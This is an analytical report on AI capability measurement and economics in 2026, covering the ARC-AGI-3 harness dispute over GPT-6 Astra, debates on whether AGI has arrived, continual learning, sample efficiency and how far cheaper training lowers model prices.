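In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on the general index, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. The two models' general scores differ by only two points, while Astra's two subject scores differ by six, or about five months of progress at the current rate. A company choosing a model to write software could easily pick the wrong one if it relied on the general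 ranking.

The three-point gap in software engineering might still be noise, because Epoch AI will calculate a subject index from as few as two benchmarks, and even a general score can be uncertain by several points. The general ranking is no more stable. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in the October edition of the index, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead at 169 points, with GPT-6.1 Sol one point behind.

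When a model's gains are uneven, its overall score depends heavily on which tests the index includes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis first gave Astra 61 on its index, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra gave far fewer false answers than Sol on a knowledge test but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The firm then rebuilt its index with harder tasks and more private tests. By 9 September, Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by six points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

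### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure learning instead of breadth. He introduced the first version in 2019, and ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, has released harder versions as models improved. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls this passive fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems when all the information is provided.

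ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

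The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for models for years, but ARC-AGI-3 did so for less than six months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The results differ because ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model can see, do and remember. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. Between moves, it keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier conversation when it gets too long.

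| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's memory features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The runs with these features also took less time and used fewer tokens, because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

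### What the gap between the two scores means

OpenAI had criticised the official harness before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the game's record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old text instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use, which would mean that 62.7% understates what Astra can do.

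ARC Prize thinks the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter harness, in ARC Prize's view, shows how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize will publish results from both harnesses from now on.

Both positions are reasonable. The adapter gives Astra no help with the rules of any game and only preserves what the model has already worked out. Human players remember why they made each move, so in this respect playing with the adapter is closer to how people play. But the Standard harness lets a model keep notes, and a very capable player should be able to write down whatever it needs. Astra's lower score there suggests that it is still poor at selecting what to record.

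The gap doesn't measure progress between models. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web made the same comparison and later corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise that the harness can't explain.

The gap also doesn't show that only Astra could reach a near-perfect score. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The Next Web reports that Nvidia also built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. The Strands figure is the developer's own claim, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results. If it is accurate, a weaker model already had much of the ability, and better software was enough for it to score far higher.

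Other harnesses change what ARC-AGI-3 measures. When one harness let Astra run its own code, ARC Prize saw it write a maze solver for one game, then add programs for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code.

### Whether Astra learns as fast as people

In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Greg Kamradt, its president, wrote in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra was a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve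 new environments.

By Chollet's definition, this is much better evidence of improved learning than a high exam score. The baseline is also demanding, because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. People have solved every game in the set, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. If the private games are about as hard, even 62.7% is above the average tester's score.

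But the number of actions measures only the practice a player gets during the game. Chollet's definition also adjusts for earlier knowledge and experience, and a developer can train a model on any number of similar games beforehand. The action count also leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for almost 1,500 attempts at a game at ARC Prize's rates, before bonuses.

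The games are also simpler than most real work, since their rules are fixed and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is one. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on this model as the moment when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called Astra impressive. He also argues in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knows how robust its new ability is, and he expects it to struggle with open-ended tasks.

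ARC-AGI-3 can't settle that disagreement, because all its games are closed-ended. It does show that a model can become much better at learning within a limited kind of task, which weakens the argument that recent progress consists only of adding one trained skill after another.

### How to test a new model

When a new model scores ten points higher on the general index, a forecaster who wants to know whether it is more general should start with tasks created after its training data ends, so that the model cannot have seen the answers. Mantell and Stewart describe such a test with Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that is nearly ten years old, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so it is fairer to compare Astra with the best human players, who win about 85%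 of their games in the original and 95% in the sequel. Astra's win rate is a fifth of theirs in the original and more than a third in the sequel, so its skill doesn't come only from what people have written about the original. A completely new game would be a harder test, though, because a sequel has much in common with its predecessor.

Testers can also separate skill from memory by changing a task's form but not its substance, for example by renaming the objects, reordering the information or asking for the answer in a different layout. If a model scores 90% on the original questions and 60% on the altered ones, a third of its score depended on details that shouldn't matter. Artificial Analysis built this kind of change into a test of simulated humanoid robots in November 2026. Each language model got five practice runs per task and then had to control the robot in scenes with different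 room layouts and lighting, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

The old and new models should run in the same harness, and preferably the comparison should be repeated in a second one. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which Astra controlled real robot arms and tried to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version. Anyone who had tested an old model with the original software and a new model with the improved software would have credited the new model with the whole improvement.

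To measure learning, the forecaster should record how performance improves with practice, and give people the same instructions and number of attempts as the model. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 50% to 60% over five attempts, while people's rises from 20% to 60%. The final scores are equal, but the people learned more during the test, and the model started with more of the skill. If the next model goes from 70% to 80%, it is better at the task but no better at learning it, which the final scores alone wouldn't show.

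Finally, the forecaster should look at subjects that developers have had little reason to optimise for. A new test is most informative when it first appears, before developers have a reason to train for it. Controlling a humanoid robot was probably one such subject for most language models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 in the simulated test, against 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model had improved well outside the usual exams. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. But none of them put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes between them. Models with high general rankings can also fail at tasks closer to ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index both fell short of the standard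 Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

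## Why skill at games, exams and conversation has not clearly become general intelligence

Several AI systems have each mastered one task that people associate with high intelligence without becoming able to do much else. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and its AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019.

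Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, writes in *AGI Progress Report* that some people thought Watson and AlphaGo represented stronger AI than they did. He recalls that IBM promoted Watson as a system for all sorts of applications.

A single language model, by contrast, can translate, write software and answer medical questions. Researchers disagree about whether this breadth amounts to general intelligence and, if it doesn't, what is missing. The disagreement matters for forecasting because cheaper training would remove some of the suggested obstacles but not others.

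### Who says AGI has arrived

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both have a commercial interest in the claim, and The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that Huang's post credited Nvidia's hardware. Earlier in the year, Huang had used a much lower bar for AGI, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

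Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They look for the kind of evidence people use to judge each other's intelligence, in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In an experiment by other researchers at their university, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The middle tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Johnson, who summarised the argument for the university, reports that they think leading models already meet the lower two.

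For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed researchers who disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told him that it arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they weren't very good. Two pioneers of AGI research disagreed. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself.

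Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high benchmark scores don't establish. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, also doubts that models have this flexibility. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

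Much of the disagreement is about whether general intelligence requires the ability to learn. Chen and colleagues say that companies demand perfect reliability and instant learning from AI, although nobody demands them from a person. That is fair, but most employers do expect a new recruit to learn the job within a few months, and someone who never could would seem to lack something important.

### Methods that suit only one task

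Computers became good at chess through a method that is of little use elsewhere. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them using criteria its engineers had tuned for chess. The method works because a program can store the exact rules of the game, see the whole board and try out moves without consequences. A sales manager can't try out different versions of a negotiation in this way before choosing one.

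That approach doesn't work for StarCraft II, where players have about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, act in real time and can't see most of what their opponent is doing. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a system that used general learning methods instead. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, which put it above 84% of ranked players. It then practised against a league of other agents. An agent that practises only against itself can keep cycling through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. Some agents in the league were therefore trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players.

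DeepMind used a general learning method to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, but the resulting skill was narrow. Players of the game choose one of three races, each with its own units and tactics. An early version of AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0, but DeepMind had trained it for only one race and one map (*AlphaStar*, 2019). The later version could play all three races, with a separate main agent for each. DeepMind (2019) expected its methods to work in many other domains, and they may, but each domain would still need its own training.

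A specialised method therefore explains Deep Blue's narrowness but not AlphaStar's, and that explanation fits language models even less well. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word is a special task, because doing it well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Models trained to do it could perform many tasks they hadn't been directly trained for. In people, language is more separate from other abilities. Brain damage can take away a person's speech but leave them able to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't separate in a language model.

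A tester can look for a specialised method by changing the task until the method stops working. If a chess piece began to move differently, somebody would have to reprogram Deep Blue, while a good human player would adapt within a few games. A language model might similarly get its results in mathematics by producing many answers and checking them. If so, its performance should drop sharply on problems whose answers it can't check.

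### Tasks that only seem easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is fairly easy to make a computer match adults at intelligence tests or board games, but extremely hard to make one that can see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

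If he is right, exams are a misleading guide to what a machine can do. Almost anybody who passes a law exam can also do everyday tasks such as making breakfast, so examiners don't need to test for them. But when a language model passes, that is no evidence that it can do those tasks. In the robot tests described earlier, leading models could hardly load a dishwasher.

Chen and colleagues reply that general intelligence doesn't require a body. Stephen Hawking could barely move and communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, yet nobody thought him less intelligent. This is a good philosophical answer, but a forecaster who wants to know which jobs AI will do still has to account for those that involve physical work, such as washing dishes.

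The paradox has become a less reliable guide over time. Recognising objects in photographs was once a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines, until developers trained neural networks on large collections of labelled images. Models also fail at work that needs no body. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Ng notes that a model trained on the whole public web still can't reliably use simple websites.

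Robotics may be less of a special case than it seems. Patel points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that people can learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, after very little practice. The hardware is therefore good enough for some jobs, but no AI system yet learns to control it as quickly as a person does. Moravec's explanation would gain support if models started to learn new office tasks quickly but continued to learn physical ones slowly, even with plenty of data. If they learned both at a similar rate, the cause would be how they learn.

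### Skills follow the training data

Ng attributes the uneven abilities of language models to what developers trained them on. The first models gained broad abilities because the public web covers a huge range of subjects. Once developers had used nearly all of it, progress became piecemeal. To improve a model in a particular programming language or a niche of finance, researchers now find or generate data for that subject, then clean it, remove duplicates and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

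Some subjects suit this process much better than others. A program can check the answers to many mathematics problems or run code, so a model can practise on a vast number of problems without a person marking the results. No program can check whether a manager handled a complaint well. Privacy also keeps most psychotherapy sessions and business negotiations out of the training data.

Beren Millidge, who argued that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, compares the present approach to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote experts' knowledge directly into software. Developers now pay doctors and scientists to write out examples of their reasoning, and train models to imitate those examples. Millidge takes the scale of this effort as a sign that models still lack the core learning ability an AGI must have, and he now expects AGI to take slightly longer than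 he did before.

Models also improve at things nobody seems to have trained them for, which is evidence against a purely piecemeal account of their progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude models getting better at Pokémon. Astra's results in the sequel to Slay the Spire, described earlier, are similar. Ng accepts that models generalise to a limited degree and expects this, together with piecemeal work, to keep progress rapid.

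People's skills also transfer less well than this debate tends to assume. The blog Wyclif's Dust points out that people spend years specialising and that even a very clever person who changes jobs has a lot to learn. On this view, AI could reason and learn as well as a human and still have to master one field at a time.

One way to test Ng's account is to compare progress in subjects with very different training data. Suppose a developer adds data for mathematics and programming but none for editing text to a particular magazine's style. If the new model makes half as many errors as the old one in the first two subjects but only a tenth fewer in the third, the result would fit Ng's account. If errors halve in all three, something broader must have improved. Outsiders can seldom run this comparison properly, because companies rarely disclose what they trained a model on.

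### Learning on the job

A deployed language model normally keeps the same parameters until its developer releases a new version, so it doesn't learn from its work the way an employee does. Hindustan Times' *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement* gives the example of a retailer's support agent that treats a claim for a damaged item as an ordinary return and applies the wrong refund policy. A staff member corrects it, but weeks later it makes the same mistake on a nearly identical claim.

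Patel thinks the main thing missing from current AI is the ability to learn on the job. People have this ability, so they don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. Developers are buying environments that teach models to navigate websites or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that if they can't, AGI is not close.

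Patel illustrates the problem with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train. Patel answers that the model would need training for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and then again for the next small task. Employees are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each part of their job.

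Patel's inference from developers' spending is weaker than his example. He concedes that it makes sense to train a model once to use common tools such as browsers, rather than have it relearn them for every customer. Employers similarly prefer recruits who already know Excel, even though they could teach it. Developers might therefore buy much of the same training even if their models learned well on the job. The better evidence is how much of a job depends on knowledge that only one company has.

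Models can already learn something during use through the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. This can include instructions, documents, past corrections and the model's own notes. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. If the retailer's agent could see every correction from the past year, it might not repeat the mistake. Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, which shows how much a model can gain from remembering what it has worked out.

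It's less clear that a longer context can replace changes to the parameters. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one participant argues that a model may be unable to consider the right answer to a really new problem, however much it has in its context. Retraining the model avoids that limit, but retraining from scratch is expensive, and repeatedly training the same model can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills.

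Companies are trying to make retraining routine anyway. Inc. Russia describes a start-up called Trajectory, whose platform collects feedback from a customer's work and automatically retrains an open model on it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers let a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own parameters, which raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best of eight reported sessions. Each session started from the original model, so the gains didn't build up. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody had replicated the result by late November 2026.

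Experts disagree about how soon better methods will come. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever shares Patel's view that this is a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more hopeful. Patel expects developers to release something they call continual learning in 2026, but thinks matching people could take another 5 to 10 years.

An employer could test this by giving a model and a new recruit the same job and the same corrections for three months. If the model's error rate stayed flat while the recruit's fell, Patel would be right about what is missing. If the model also improved, using only its notes, a long enough context might be sufficient for that job.

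### Compute efficiency and sample efficiency

Sample efficiency measures how many examples, or how much practice, a system needs to reach a result. It is different from the compute efficiency described earlier, and one can improve while the other stays the same or gets worse.

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A method that reaches the same result with half the parameters and the same text therefore halves the compute, but the model still needs just as many examples. Chinchilla, for example, used compute better than Gopher, beating it with a smaller model and more text, but by the scaling law the smaller model learned slightly less from each token.

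Models need far more text than people do. Somebody who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth would read about 1.75 billion words by the age of 20. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is about 600 times as many. The gap is also large in games. DeepMind reports that each of the early AlphaStar agents had up to 200 years of practice, whereas StarCraft II had been on sale for less than nine years, so no human opponent could have practised for nearly as long. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* puts the gap between teenagers and Waymo, the driverless-car company, at 10,000-fold for driving.

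More compute makes up for only a small part of this. In the scaling law described earlier, the size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β are about equal at the recommended balance. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could double without raising the loss. The data term doubles when D falls by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is about 10 if β is 0.3, a value close to published estimates. By this formula, unlimited compute would reduce the text needed to a tenth, still 60 times what our tireless reader managed. Any further saving would have to come from a better learning method.

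These comparisons are somewhat unfair. A teenager who starts driving lessons has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move, and was born with abilities shaped by evolution. A language model starts with random parameters, so its pre-training has to supply what people get from both evolution and earlier experience. It may be fairer to count only the examples a model needs after pre-training, when it can often learn a simple task from a handful in its context.

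An AI system that needs more practice than a person can still learn a skill sooner. The AlphaStar agents got their 200 years of experience in 14 days, because many copies of the game ran at once. In a comment on Patel's essay, Kokotajlo argues that a group of AI agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person but could still learn a new job faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting the data. Running many copies doesn't help with every skill. Kokotajlo's example is winning a war, since nobody can practise in 1,000 different wars at once. Patel also expects diminishing returns, because the second thousand AI consultants would learn much less that is new than the first thousand.

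For a forecaster, the difference matters most when data is scarce. Suppose a firm has 500 past cases of a rare type of insurance fraud, and a model needs 50,000 to learn to spot it. A tenfold fall in training compute would make processing 50,000 cases cheaper, but the firm would still have only 500. If the firm could simulate realistic cases, cheaper compute would help a great deal, because the firm could generate as many as it needed.

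To tell whether sample efficiency is improving, researchers would have to count the examples that successive models need to learn the same unfamiliar task. If the number fell from 1,000 to 300 to 100 over three generations, models would be getting better at learning. If it stayed at 1,000 while training compute fell tenfold each generation, only the compute efficiency of training would be improving.

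### Whether enough separate skills would be enough

Slow learning might matter less if developers can train models for one skill after another. Kokotajlo describes a production line in which AI companies find valuable skills that models lack, build data and environments to teach those skills, and add this material to the next training run. He thinks this could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models learned much less efficiently than people. With enough varied practice, models might also learn how to handle new situations in general, just as they picked up common sense from varied text.

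Even a small amount of transfer between skills would greatly shorten training. Suppose the economy needs 1,000 skills and developers can train 50 a year. If each skill takes the same effort, they need 20 years. If each finished skill reduces the effort for the next by 0.1%, they need about 13 years, and if it reduces it by 1%, they need only 2.

Patel objects that there is no fixed list of 1,000 skills. Work differs between companies, between people and from one day to the next, so no set of skills a developer chooses in advance can cover a whole job. If 50 new skills appeared every year in the example, a production line with no transfer would never get closer to finishing. Transfer is therefore the most important thing to measure. A good test would train otherwise identical models in 10, 100 and 1,000 environments and compare how much practice each then needs in a new one. Kokotajlo himself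 wants to know whether models generalise further as their training becomes more varied, but the evidence is hard to get because companies keep their training data secret.

Kokotajlo and Patel also disagree about whether AI could speed up the search for a better learning method. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. Kokotajlo replies that AI needn't solve it alone. If human-like learning is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, he argues, models that write most of the code and help analyse experiments might cut that to 1 to 3 years.

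### How quickly missing abilities have appeared

Predictions about what language models can't do have often gone out of date quickly. In November 2025, one critic could still argue that no language model had ever produced a correct and original idea in any academic field. In 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who reject the claim that AGI has arrived, accepted that models had solved some open problems in mathematics. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark remained difficult for less than six months.

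Chen and colleagues think this record discredits the sceptics. They call theories that "retreat before each new success" dogma, because such theories always predict that models will fail at whatever comes next. Patel defends some of the retreat. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that such work takes more than he had realised.

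Revising a definition after a surprise is reasonable, but someone who does it every time can never turn out to be wrong. Sceptics can avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, have listed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Patel expects that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but that AI will not have automated all knowledge work.

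## Estimating how far cheaper training lowers the price users pay

A model can be worth paying for without being generally intelligent, as long as it does some job well enough for its price. The lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but only some of that fall comes from cheaper training.

### From training compute to price

Prices fall for several reasons, and some of them would go on lowering prices even if training stopped getting more efficient.

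| Source of a lower price | Needs a newly trained model? | Needs more efficient training? |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model with the same ability | Yes | Usually |
| Distillation | Yes | No, though it makes the teacher cheaper |
| Using fewer parameters per token | Yes | No |
| Faster inference software | No | No |
| Cheaper hardware | No | No |
| Competition between sellers | No | No, though it lets in more sellers |

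A gain in training efficiency lowers running costs only if the developer uses it to make the model smaller. Suppose training becomes four times as efficient. If the new method lets a model of the same size learn as much from a quarter of the text, each answer costs as much to produce as before. If the developer instead keeps Chinchilla's ratio of training text to parameters and halves both, each token takes half as much compute to process. With that ratio fixed, running costs fall by the square root of the training gain, so a tenfold gain cuts them by a factor of about 3.2.

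Mixture-of-experts designs save more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, an 18-fold saving. Developers have to choose this design before training, but they can apply other savings to a finished model, such as storing its parameters with fewer digits.

Sellers also have to recover the cost of training, so the effect of cheaper training on price depends on how much they sell. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $1.50 per million tokens to run. If customers use 200 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the seller breaks even at $2 per million, of which 50 cents pays for training. Making training ten times cheaper lowers the break-even price to $1.55, or by 22%. If customers use only 20 trillion tokens, the same change lowers the break-even price from $6.50 to $2, or by 69%. Cheaper training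 therefore lowers the break-even price most for specialised models with few users.

Competition can push prices below break-even, because sellers have already paid for training and may accept any price above the running cost. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. That assumes DeepSeek was making a profit. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) claims that sellers with spare capacity are running models at a loss to win customers. If so, some of the price fall may not last. Pressure on prices continued in 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

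### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises *The Plunging Price of Thought*, an Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date, counting the number of tokens it used as well as the price of each token. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists their five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond for science, FrontierMath and a mock AIME competition for mathematics, chess puzzles, and puzzles from an unnamed game.

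On average, the price fell 47% a quarter. Adding up four such falls would give an impossible 188%. Each quarter leaves 53% of the previous price, so a year leaves 0.53⁴, or 7.9%. That makes the price about 13 times lower, as Roodman and Bye report. The same calculation works for their other rates:

| What the rate covers | Fall per quarter | Price left after a year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
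| All five benchmarks | 47% | 7.9% | 13 |
| Games | 39–43% | 11–14% | 7–10 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 5–6% | 16–19 |
| A newly reached score | 66% | 1.3% | 75 |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 21% | 4.7 |

The last two rows show that extrapolating from a recent breakthrough is risky. A price that keeps falling 75-fold a year falls about 5,600-fold in two years, but only about 350-fold if the rate slows steadily from 75 to 4.7 over that time. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up, but Pplware notes that the report did not test this explanation.

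Their best-known example is one of these early falls. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, less than 18 months later. The score is adjusted for guessing, so 75% means getting 81.25% of the questions right. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold. The starting date looks wrong, though. Roodman and Bye use 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, but o3 itself came out on 16 April. Counting from April would raise the rate to more than 150-fold a year.

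These figures describe a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, which few real customers do. Tuning models to the benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall in price. Roodman and Bye give the 13-fold rate for the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the measurements start in 2023 and the earlier part is extrapolated.

### Separating better methods from hardware and competition

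In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to work out why prices fell. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. Then they estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that beat every earlier one on either score or price.

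Gundlach and colleagues also ran the analysis on open-weight models alone. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware prices and attributed what was left to better algorithms, which they define broadly to include better data and distillation. The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach a given score, with 90% intervals in brackets.

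| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

Dividing the first column by the second gives the effect of competition, a factor of about 1.2 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. For software engineering, the interval is so wide that prices may not have fallen.

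The threefold figure for algorithms is similar on two benchmarks, but it is less secure than that suggests because it depends on leaving out models that were neither better nor cheaper than earlier ones. When all open-weight models are included, prices on GPQA Diamond fall by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and adjusting for hardware turns that fall into a slight rise. The hardware adjustment is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year, so they divide the yearly price factor by 1.43. But the title of their source refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5.

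Neither number measures a chip's value for inference well, because moving data in and out of memory can matter as much as arithmetic. Jason Li's figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* show that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If the price of arithmetic understates how much hardware improved, some of the threefold gain came from better hardware.

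Even if the figure is right, it includes savings from inference software and mixture-of-experts designs, which don't depend on cheaper training. Cheaper training therefore probably accounts for less than a threefold fall in price each year, not counting its indirect effect of letting in more competitors.

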